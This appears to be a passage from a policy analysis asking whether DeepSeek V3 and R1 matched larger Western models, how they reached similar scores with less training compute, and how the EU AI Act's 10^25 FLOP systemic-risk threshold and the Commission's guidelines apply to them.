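The argument for counting a teacher's training is that the student may owe much of its ability to it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could train a teacher and distil it into a student with similar abilities, while keeping the student's own training below the threshold. Writing before the guidelines, they thought the Act was unclear about teachers that were themselves below the threshold. The Commission has since exempted the training of every teacher, whatever its size, so this loophole remains.

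Adding the teacher's full compute to the student's total would be a bad solution. A one-billion-parameter student trained on a few thousand answers from Llama 3.1 405B would have 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP added to its total, which would put it in the systemic-risk class even though it could do very little. If AI-written text on the web also counted, almost any new model might enter that class. A provider that used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic could not calculate the total, because neither company has published its training compute.

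Pistillo and Villalobos propose a middle course, in which regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. A small student model would still count as small. A multiplier of only 2.5 would bring V3 to 10^25, but it trained almost entirely on ordinary text, and post-training took less than 1 per cent of its compute. A multiplier meant for a model that learned mainly from a teacher would exaggerate how much V3 gained. Pistillo and Villalobos also admit that their estimates of the savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them, so tenfold is a weak basis for legal duties.

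A narrow rule is also easier to comply with and to check. A company can give early notice only if it can plan its compute in advance. It can do that for a pretraining run, but it cannot know how many experiments it will need or how much compute a rival used to train a teacher model. Outsiders could calculate V3's total from two published counts, but they could not have checked a figure for two years of experiments.

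Two proposals would have narrowed the rule further by disregarding small amounts of compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, arguing that smaller amounts rarely create new general abilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* would excuse developers from detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. It also describes R1 as having devoted about 20 per cent of its compute to post-training, in line with Epoch AI's mistaken January estimate.

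R1's additional training probably used closer to 1 per cent of V3's compute, so both proposals would have excluded it. Yet reinforcement learning had raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME about fivefold. Leaving out such small amounts of compute hardly changes the total, but they can have a large effect on what the model can do. Counting every operation in R1's reinforcement learning would not make the total reflect that improvement, because the compute involved was too small.

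## Judging whether the models matched larger Western ones

The case against the threshold depends on V3 and R1 having matched other developers' models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. "Matched" could mean equalling the best model available, equalling at least one model above the threshold, or coming close to the best. Scores from the time show that both equalled some larger Western models. Neither equalled the best model overall, although R1 came close and equalled it in mathematics.

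### The comparison models

An ideal comparison model would have known training compute and a release date close to those of V3 and R1. None of the four obvious candidates has both.

| Model | Version DeepSeek compared | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's own figure |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | unknown | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | about 2.7 × 10^25 | Outside estimate for the June 2024 version |
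| o1 | December 2024 | unknown | – |

Meta's figure is slightly above the 3.6 × 10^25 given by the rule of thumb because Meta used somewhat more than 15 trillion tokens. The Claude figure comes from Epoch AI, which labels it speculative and gives none for the October version. Epoch also gives no figure for GPT-4o, but it estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o would therefore be above 10^25 FLOP if it took at least half as much compute as GPT-4, which seems likely, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. Llama is the only one of the four that certainly passed that threshold, and it was already five months old when V3 came out.

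### V3 against Llama, GPT-4o and Claude

DeepSeek itself tested V3 and its rivals and published 22 results for each model. The table shows seven of them as percentages. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions. LiveCodeBench uses recent programming-contest problems, SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, and SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts.

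| Test | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ahead of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 | Llama |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | Claude |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | Claude |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.5 | 28.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 | none |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 | Claude |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 | GPT-4o, Claude |
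| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 | none |

Of the 22 results, V3 beat Llama on 21, GPT-4o on 20 and Claude on 16. Llama's only win was on MMLU, where all four models scored within 1.4 points of each other. Their GPQA scores were spread over 15 points, with V3 behind Claude but ahead of the other two.

V3's largest leads were in mathematics and contest programming, and it trailed Claude in science, factual recall and repairing real software. DeepSeek attributes V3's low score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, to devoting more of the model's training to Chinese text. V3 beat GPT-4o and Claude on a Chinese version of the test.

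Beating Llama is less impressive than the gap in compute suggests. DeepSeek also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the threshold. Yet Qwen tied or beat Llama on 10 of the 22 results. Llama seems to have been weak for its compute, and Alibaba had come near Llama's performance while staying below the threshold and without using DeepSeek's design.

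### R1 against o1

OpenAI's o1 is the natural comparison for R1 because both are reasoning models. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because OpenAI's service is hard to access from mainland China. The table covers the ten benchmarks that have scores for both models.

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 30.1 | 47.0 | o1 by 16.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3 | 61.7 | o1 by 8.4 |
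| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 75.7 | o1 by 4.2 |
| MMLU | 90.8 | 91.8 | o1 by 1.0 |
| Codeforces (percentile among human contestants) | 96.3 | 96.6 | o1 by 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2 | 48.9 | R1 by 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 79.2 | R1 by 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 96.4 | R1 by 0.9 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 92.2 | 90.2 | R1 by 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 63.4 | R1 by 2.5 |

Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks shared by R1 and o1, and o1 scored higher on six. That count includes Codeforces twice, because DeepSeek lists both a percentile and a rating, and o1 was ahead on both. If Codeforces is counted once, each model leads on five benchmarks.

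R1 never led o1 by more than 2.5 points, while o1 led R1 by more than 4 on three benchmarks. Several of the narrower leads are weak evidence of a difference between the models. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so R1's 0.6-point lead on it is equivalent to about a fifth of one question.

R1 did best on mathematics and contest programming, the kinds of problems its reinforcement learning had concentrated on. It scored below GPT-4o and far below o1 on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

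### Compute spent on answering

R1 and V3 share a pretrained base, so comparing them shows how much difference the later training made. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024 against V3's 39.2, and 71.5 on GPQA against 59.1. The additional training took only about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as training V3. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 42.0 to 49.2. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation takes a long time. R1 did slightly worse than V3 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions.

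R1 also uses much more compute each time it answers. DeepSeek gave R1 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. It solved 61.8 per cent and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent with an average of 711 tokens.

At about 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, one of R1's answers takes roughly 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP, which is negligible compared with the training run. R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is 6 × 10^24 below the threshold. R1 would use enough compute to fill that gap by answering about 4.5 billion such problems. The compute used to answer them doesn't count toward a training threshold, however many people use the model.

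A model has to learn to use long answers before extra compute when answering helps much. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers to each AIME 2024 question, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. R1 needed little training to learn to use long answers.

Some of V3's lead in mathematics may have the same source, because DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on reasoning written by an R1 model. In DeepSeek's experiment on V2.5, an earlier model, such data raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent but doubled the average answer length. For R1, o1 is a fairer comparison than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since o1 also reasons at length.

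### Problems with the reported scores

DeepSeek chose the benchmarks and ran its own models on them. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish results that make their models look good.

V3 lost one of its leads over Claude when DeepSeek repeated the coding test LiveCodeBench. In DeepSeek's December 2024 report, V3 scored 40.5 per cent and Claude 36.3 per cent on questions from August to November 2024. In the R1 paper, which uses questions from August 2024 to January 2025, Claude was ahead by 38.9 to 36.2 per cent. DeepSeek had also raised the limit on answer length, so the newer questions may not fully explain the change. A four-point lead on one coding test is weak evidence of how the models compare.

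A high score may also reflect memory instead of ability if the model's training text included the test questions, a problem called contamination. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million documents in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. The base model's training text runs to July 2024, so it could also include discussions of the AIME held earlier that year.

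The 2025 AIME was a better test than the 2024 one because its questions came out after DeepSeek had trained R1. DeepSeek reports that, on one 15-question paper, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers (75 per cent) and o1 averaged 12.0 (80 per cent). R1's ability in mathematics was therefore mostly real. V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers (22 per cent), down from 39.2 per cent on the 2024 questions, while GPT-4o's score rose slightly. The drop might mean that contamination had inflated V3's earlier score, but 15 questions are too few to be sure.

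Votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, provide some evidence from outside the company. DeepSeek reports that four days after R1's release, the model shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. This shows that people liked R1's answers about as much as o1's. It's weaker evidence about difficult technical work, which most voters can't easily check.

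### Independent measurements

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks to put models on one scale. Epoch AI says individual benchmarks become too easy within one to three years. The index assigns 130 to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

| Model | Release | Index score | Uncertainty range | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
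| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 139.0–143.7 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 136.9–141.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 138.7 | 135.4–140.1 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| V3, March 2025 version | March 2025 | 136.5 | 132.4–138.3 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | October 2024 | 134.1 | 128.6–138.9 | – |
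| GPT-4o, November version | November 2024 | 129.8 | 125.8–133.4 | – |

R1 scored about the same as Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that Epoch AI estimates took almost 90 times as much training compute. That match is far more striking than V3's with Llama. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored higher than Grok 3 with about a tenth of the compute, which further shows how loosely compute and capability can be related.

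R1's score is 3.4 points below o1's. The o1 score comes from a later Epoch AI table, in which other models score 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than in the table used for R1, so the real gap is probably closer to 3 points. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, that is a little under three months of progress. R1 came out a month after o1, so R1 was roughly four months behind.

The table includes only the March 2025 update of V3, and the December release probably scored lower. The update scored about the same as o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. It also scored above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its range overlaps with theirs.

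The US government published its own tests in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared R1, R1's May update and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

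CAISI's results are good evidence that DeepSeek was behind in the summer of 2025, but they can't settle how R1 compared with its rivals in January, because all four American models came out four to seven months after R1. CAISI also didn't test the original V3. The announcement is openly political, with the commerce secretary declaring that American AI "dominates". However, software engineering was already one of V3's weaker areas against Claude in DeepSeek's own tests, so CAISI's finding there fits the earlier evidence.

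CAISI later found DeepSeek's own scores for V4-Pro too generous. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI put it about eight months behind, close to GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. It nearly matched the best American models only in mathematics. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. If DeepSeek's scores from 2024 were similarly generous, V3 and R1 were somewhat weaker than they appear in its tables.

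### How far behind DeepSeek was

In January 2025, Epoch AI compared V3's base model with those of American companies and estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from its compute. This is the most quoted estimate of DeepSeek's lag. A company's lag in capability can be smaller than its lag in efficiency if it uses more compute, or larger if it has fewer chips.

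Estimates of capability give similar figures. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute compared the leading Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models and put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, falling to four to seven months in 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

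All the scores for V3 and R1 are now out of date. By October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

### What each model matched at release

| | Equal to the best available | Equal to models above 10^25 FLOP | Close behind the best |
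|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | No | Yes | Yes among models without long reasoning; further behind o1 |
| R1, January 2025 | Only in mathematics and contest programming | Yes | Yes, by roughly four months |

V3 did not match the best Western models available at the time. The clearest evidence is o1, which scored 79.2 per cent on AIME 2024, twice V3's score, and was almost 17 points ahead on GPQA. The case for V3 is stronger if reasoning models are left out, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still ahead on science and real software work. V3 did match Llama, which is known to be above the compute threshold because Meta disclosed its training compute. Comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude also suggest that V3 matched models above the threshold, but they depend on guesses about those models' compute.

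R1 matched models above the compute threshold, whatever o1's unknown training compute was. It beat Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most tests, though with much longer answers, and equalled Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index. The claim that it equalled the best models is harder to judge. R1's results on new AIME questions support that claim in mathematics, but o1 had a large lead in factual recall and smaller leads in science and code editing, which count against the claim in general.

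The answer also depends on whether "the best" includes models the public couldn't yet use. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1's release, but didn't release it until April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, o3 is more than 7 points above R1, or about six months of progress.

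## Explaining how less compute produced similar scores

DeepSeek's engineers made V3 cheaper to train in several ways, but only some of them reduced the number of operations. Sending each token to only a few of the model's many experts reduced it, and better training data probably did too. Eight-bit arithmetic made the operations faster, which lowered the cost but did not move V3's training compute any further below 10^25 FLOP.

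| Technique | Main saving | FLOP for a given capability | DeepSeek's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse expert routing | Training compute | Lower | Comparison with dense models on the same data |
| New way of balancing experts | Training compute | Slightly lower | Tests with and without it |
| Multi-token prediction | Training compute | Probably lower | Tests with and without it |
| Better data | Training compute | Probably lower | None published |
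| 8-bit arithmetic | Time and money | Unchanged | Comparison with 16-bit training |
| Overlapped communication | Time and money | Unchanged | Formulas for idle time |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when the model is in use | Little changed | Tests in the V2 paper |

### Techniques that reduce the operations needed

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) described the kind of expert routing that V3 uses. The method splits each expert into smaller ones and has the router pick proportionally more of them, which takes the same compute but allows many more combinations. For example, splitting 16 experts into 64 and picking 8 instead of 2 raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to over 4.4 billion. The method also adds shared experts that process every token, so that the other experts don't all have to learn common knowledge.

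DeepSeek tested the design by training a sparse model and a dense one on the same 2 trillion tokens. The sparse model had 16.4 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion were active, and the dense one had 6.9 billion. The sparse model used 40.5 per cent as much compute, and its scores were similar overall. It did better on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (64.8 per cent against 59.7), but worse on MMLU (45.0 against 48.2), which the researchers attribute to its much smaller attention layers. In a larger trial, a 145-billion-parameter sparse model roughly matched a 67-billion-parameter dense one with 28.5 per cent of the compute, and a variant with half as many active experts did so with 18.2 per cent. Both sparse models scored lower than the dense one on MMLU.

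Those ratios would mean that sparse routing cuts training compute by a factor of 2.5 to 5.5, but they may not apply to V3. The larger trial used 245 billion training tokens, a sixtieth as many as V3. V3 is also sparser than any model in these trials, with 5.5 per cent of its parameters active. DeepSeek trained both the sparse and the dense models, so another company's best dense model might have been harder to match.

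A router can repeatedly choose the same few experts, leaving the others with little to learn from. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective to spread the tokens out, but this also steers the router away from its best choices. For V3, DeepSeek relied mainly on a small correction that lowers an expert's score when it is overloaded and raises it when it is underused. On a 229-billion-parameter model, the change raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 70.7 to 74.5 per cent and lowered MMLU from 68.3 to 67.2. In smaller experiments, a penalty calculated over a whole batch of text worked just as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the router use some experts more than others within a single passage, and other developers could get it without DeepSeek's method.

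Multi-token prediction, in which V3 learns to predict two tokens ahead, adds operations to each training step, so it saves compute overall only if the model learns enough extra from the same text. In DeepSeek's larger experiment, it raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5 to 53.7 per cent and on GSM8K from 72.3 to 74.0, but the MMLU score fell by 0.9 points and the model was hardly any better at predicting ordinary text. DeepSeek trained the models with and without multi-token prediction on the same amount of text, not with the same compute, so the extra operations may account for part of the gain. The experiments also used less than a tenth as many tokens as V3's pretraining.

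DeepSeek says it improved on V2's training data by including more mathematics and code, covering more languages and removing more repetition. It published no test of how much this helped, but the base models' scores provide some indirect evidence. Llama 3.1 405B's base model is slightly better than V3-Base at predicting text from the Pile, a large general collection, and scores 5.5 points higher on a reading comprehension test. V3-Base leads by 12.6 points on the mathematics test MATH and by 10.3 on the coding test HumanEval. We would expect this pattern if V3's choice of training text accounted for much of its advantage. Distillation from R1 can't explain it, because DeepSeek did that only in post-training.

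According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what researchers call algorithmic progress across the industry might come from better data.

### Techniques that save time or memory

Eight-bit arithmetic is faster than 16-bit, but its rounding errors can ruin the training. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one very large value would not reduce the precision of all the others, and regularly transferred running sums to a 32-bit format. It compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and the training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by less than 0.25 per cent. When DeepSeek used coarser groups for one type of calculation, the training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down. At best, the 8-bit method matches 16-bit training, so it can't explain V3's high scores.

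DeepSeek also divided V3's layers among 16 groups of chips that work in sequence, like stations on an assembly line. Its schedule, DualPipe, reduces idle time by feeding text in from both ends of the line and sending data between chips while they calculate. This shortens the training run without changing the number of operations. DeepSeek published formulas for the idle time instead of a measured comparison. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the formulas imply about a third of the idle time of a standard schedule.

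Multi-head latent attention, which compresses V3's record of earlier tokens, mainly saves memory after training. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. With the same attention heads and no compression, it would store 32,768, or 57 times as many.

Other ways of shrinking this record can make a model less capable. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's method did significantly better than two of them in the V2 paper's tests, but is unsure how much to trust those results. If the results are right, the method may also have contributed somewhat to V3's quality.

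### V3 compared with the usual rate of progress

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a model released t months later should need less compute by a factor of:

g^(t/12)

The standard estimate of g is about 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which treats each year's progress as if it gave developers a larger model and more training text. Its data cover pretraining from 2012 to 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor, put the rate at about 4 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both figures and a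 third estimate of about 3 for open models. Amodei called his figure a guess, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and five months after Llama 3.1 405B. At a threefold yearly rate, the calculation gives:

GPT-4: expected saving 3^(21/12) ≈ 6.8; actual saving (2.1 × 10^25) / (3.3 × 10^24) ≈ 6.4

Llama 3.1 405B: expected saving 3^(5/12) ≈ 1.6; actual saving (3.8 × 10^25) / (3.3 × 10^24) ≈ 11.5

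V3 is almost exactly on the trend when compared with GPT-4, although GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate. When compared with Llama, V3 is far off the trend, and progress would have to be about 350-fold a year to explain the difference.

Llama is a poor baseline because it was inefficient for its time. Meta released it as a dense model six months after Dai and colleagues published their results on sparse routing. If their savings of 59.5 to 71.5 per cent carried over to Llama's scale, a sparse model of similar quality would have taken 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 3.3 to 4.7 times V3's total. That gap is still larger than five months of ordinary progress would explain, but V3's data and other techniques could plausibly account for much of it. The 11.5-fold gap comes mostly from differences between the two companies' methods, some of which were already public when Llama came out.

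Models trained with similar compute can also score quite differently. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, used about twice as much compute as V3 but scored well below it. If the compute needed for a given score falls threefold a year, it should halve in the eight months between the two releases, so V3's higher score put it ahead of the trend.

### Newer estimates of the rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a faster rate. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They then modelled capability as:

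capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three Llama families, in each of which Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential shows that the compute required for a given score fell by a factor of about 6 each year. For the models with the most efficient methods, the factor was about 9.

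These estimates are very uncertain. The main one ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, depending on which Llama family k comes from. The model also assumes that progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, an assumption Ho and colleagues had too little data to test.

MIRI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, which it calls catch-up progress. It fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used compute most efficiently, and included gains from post-training. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought a factor of 16 to 26 was reasonable for the fall in compute needed to reach a benchmark score, but too high for algorithmic progress itself. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models gain part of their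 scores by using more compute on each answer.

| Yearly rate | Expected saving since GPT-4 | Expected saving since Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 (Amodei) | 11 | 1.8 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 23 | 2.1 |
| 16 (MIRI, low) | 128 | 3.2 |
| 60 (MIRI, high) | 1,290 | 5.5 |
| V3's actual saving | 6.4 | 11.5 |

None of these rates fully accounts for the compute gap between V3 and Llama. V3 was considerably more capable than GPT-4, so DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with less compute than it used for V3. Comparing the two models' compute directly is therefore misleading, because it makes V3 seem behind the trend at the faster rates.

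Ho and colleagues' scale allows a rough correction. They place GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.97. If V3 belongs between GPT-4o and Claude, its lead over GPT-4 is equivalent to using 2.8 to 9 times as much compute. Multiplying that by 6.4 gives a total reduction in compute of 18 to 58 times over 21 months, or about 5 to 10 times a year. V3 was ahead of the older trend of threefold a year but close to the newer trend of sixfold a year.

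### Whether V3 was a break from the trend

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". At his fourfold rate, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have been 3 to 4 times cheaper by then. He judged V3 to be weaker than those models, a difference worth about a factor of 2 in cost, so a saving of about 8 times would have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he concluded that V3, at about $6 million, was on trend at best.

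His figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. He also wrote that V3 performed close to American models 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Multiplying by his factor of 2 for weaker performance gives a normal saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper, so it could have been a little ahead of the trend or a little behind it.

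The argument is also about dollars, which a FLOP threshold does not measure. Using 8-bit arithmetic lowers the cost of training without lowering the FLOP count. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute is about 8 times V3's total in FLOP. That ratio happens to equal the saving Amodei called normal, but it is above the corrected range.

Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, and he was defending export controls that DeepSeek's success seemed to undermine. But he credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in mixture of experts and in the storage of earlier tokens. This fits his main claim, because a steady trend is made up of many such innovations. He estimated that every leading company regularly finds small improvements that multiply training efficiency by about 1.2, and occasionally finds ones that multiply it by about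 10.

R1 is a stronger case for a break from the steady yearly trend. By DeepSeek's figures, its further training took about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as training V3, yet it doubled the AIME score, which the trend would not predict. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post about the essay, asked whether Amodei was deliberately underemphasising R1-Zero. Amodei argued that R1 essentially replicated o1, at a time when reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. If he was right, reasoning models broke the trend for the whole industry, and OpenAI's o1 did so before R1.

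Ho and colleagues found some support for an industry-wide change. On their scale, the most capable models improved by 0.35 points per year before April 2024 and by 0.69 points per year afterwards. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none, and April 2024 was some months before the first reasoning models came out. On balance, V3 looks like a good model made at a time of rapid improvement, while R1 benefited early from a new method that other companies were also adopting.

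### How quickly a fixed line ages

If V3's efficiency was on trend, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date at a predictable pace. The table shows how the compute needed to reach a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall over time.

| Yearly rate | FLOP needed a year later | Time until V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10 months |
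| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3 months |

Even at the slowest estimated rate of efficiency gains, a model trained with a third of the threshold compute could match one trained at the threshold after a year. Amodei's view that V3 was unremarkable is therefore a bigger problem for a fixed threshold than the view that it was a breakthrough. A single breakthrough would require one correction, after which the threshold might work for some time, but a steady trend makes it wrong again every year. Regulators can't plan those corrections with much confidence while estimates of the rate range from 3 to 60 times a year.

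Developers won't necessarily use less compute as the amount needed for a given capability falls. Amodei expects companies to put every saving into more capable models because those models are so valuable. DeepSeek did this with V4-Pro, which used nearly three times as much pretraining compute as V3. So as models below a fixed compute threshold reach the capabilities once associated with it, the most advanced models can move further above it.

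## Classifying the models under EU law

V3 and R1 are general-purpose models under the AI Act. Neither was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Act also places a model in that class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate others. R1 was a plausible candidate, but the Commission appears not to have designated it. The 10^25 threshold was still in place in late 2026.

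### V3 and R1 as general-purpose models

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training V3 took 33 to 40 times that much compute. The test excludes narrow models, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, but V3 and R1 handle far too many kinds of task for that exclusion to apply.

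The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, so DeepSeek's location in China makes no difference. The Commission counts uploading weights to a public repository and offering a chatbot on a website, even for free, as placing a model on the market, and DeepSeek did both.

At first it was less clear whether R1 was a separate model. In her CSIS analysis, Caroli considered what would happen if the AI Office treated R1 as a fine-tuned version of an existing model. DeepSeek would then have had to do little more than add information to the existing documentation, and European companies using similar methods would have avoided almost all of the Act's rules.

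In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and that anything the same provider later builds from that run is still the same model. V3 and R1 are therefore legally one model, and the versions up to V3.2 probably belong to it too. Even the whole family's combined training compute, about 6 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the 10^25 threshold.

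A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For V3, that threshold is roughly 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's further training used at most about 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming it ran at V3's pretraining speed. A European start-up that had turned V3-Base into R1 would therefore have had none of a provider's duties, even though its model would have scored twice as high as V3 on the AIME. So Caroli's prediction holds for companies that build on DeepSeek's weights, but not for DeepSeek.

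### High-impact capabilities below 10^25

The compute threshold in Article 51(2) only creates a presumption. Under Article 51(1)(a), any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities is in the systemic-risk class, regardless of its training compute. The Commission accepts that a model enters the class as soon as it meets this condition, and that its provider must then follow the stricter rules.

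It is harder to say whether a provider below the threshold has to assess its own model and notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission when its model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is about capability. Read literally, Article 52 would have required DeepSeek to compare R1 with the best models and, if it matched them, notify the Commission within two weeks.

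The European Commission reads the duty to notify more narrowly. It requires notification only under conditions that create a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and for now it recognises only two. Either the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or a company modifies a model already classified as having systemic risk, using enough compute to become the provider of the modified model. On this reading, DeepSeek did not have to notify the Commission about V3 or R1, however capable they were.

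The EU AI Act requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for evaluating a model's capabilities, but the Commission has not yet specified them. A provider would therefore have to choose its own benchmarks and comparison models, and the result for V3 and R1 depends largely on that choice.

But under the literal reading, a provider below the threshold could, oddly, owe all the duties of the systemic-risk class without having to tell anyone, and without an official way to find out whether it owes them. In its questions and answers, the Commission even calls the capability route the "compute threshold condition", which suggests that it doesn't expect the route to cover models below the threshold for now. Since the guidelines are not binding, the Court of Justice could still adopt the literal reading.

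It could have been argued that R1 had high-impact capabilities when it was released. It equalled o1 in mathematics and contest programming and was roughly four months behind the best models overall. The Act's phrase "match or exceed" seems to exclude a model with that lag. However, the Commission also describes the test as whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models", and a model can be in the leading group without being first. The argument for V3 was weaker under either wording because o1 was already well ahead of it.

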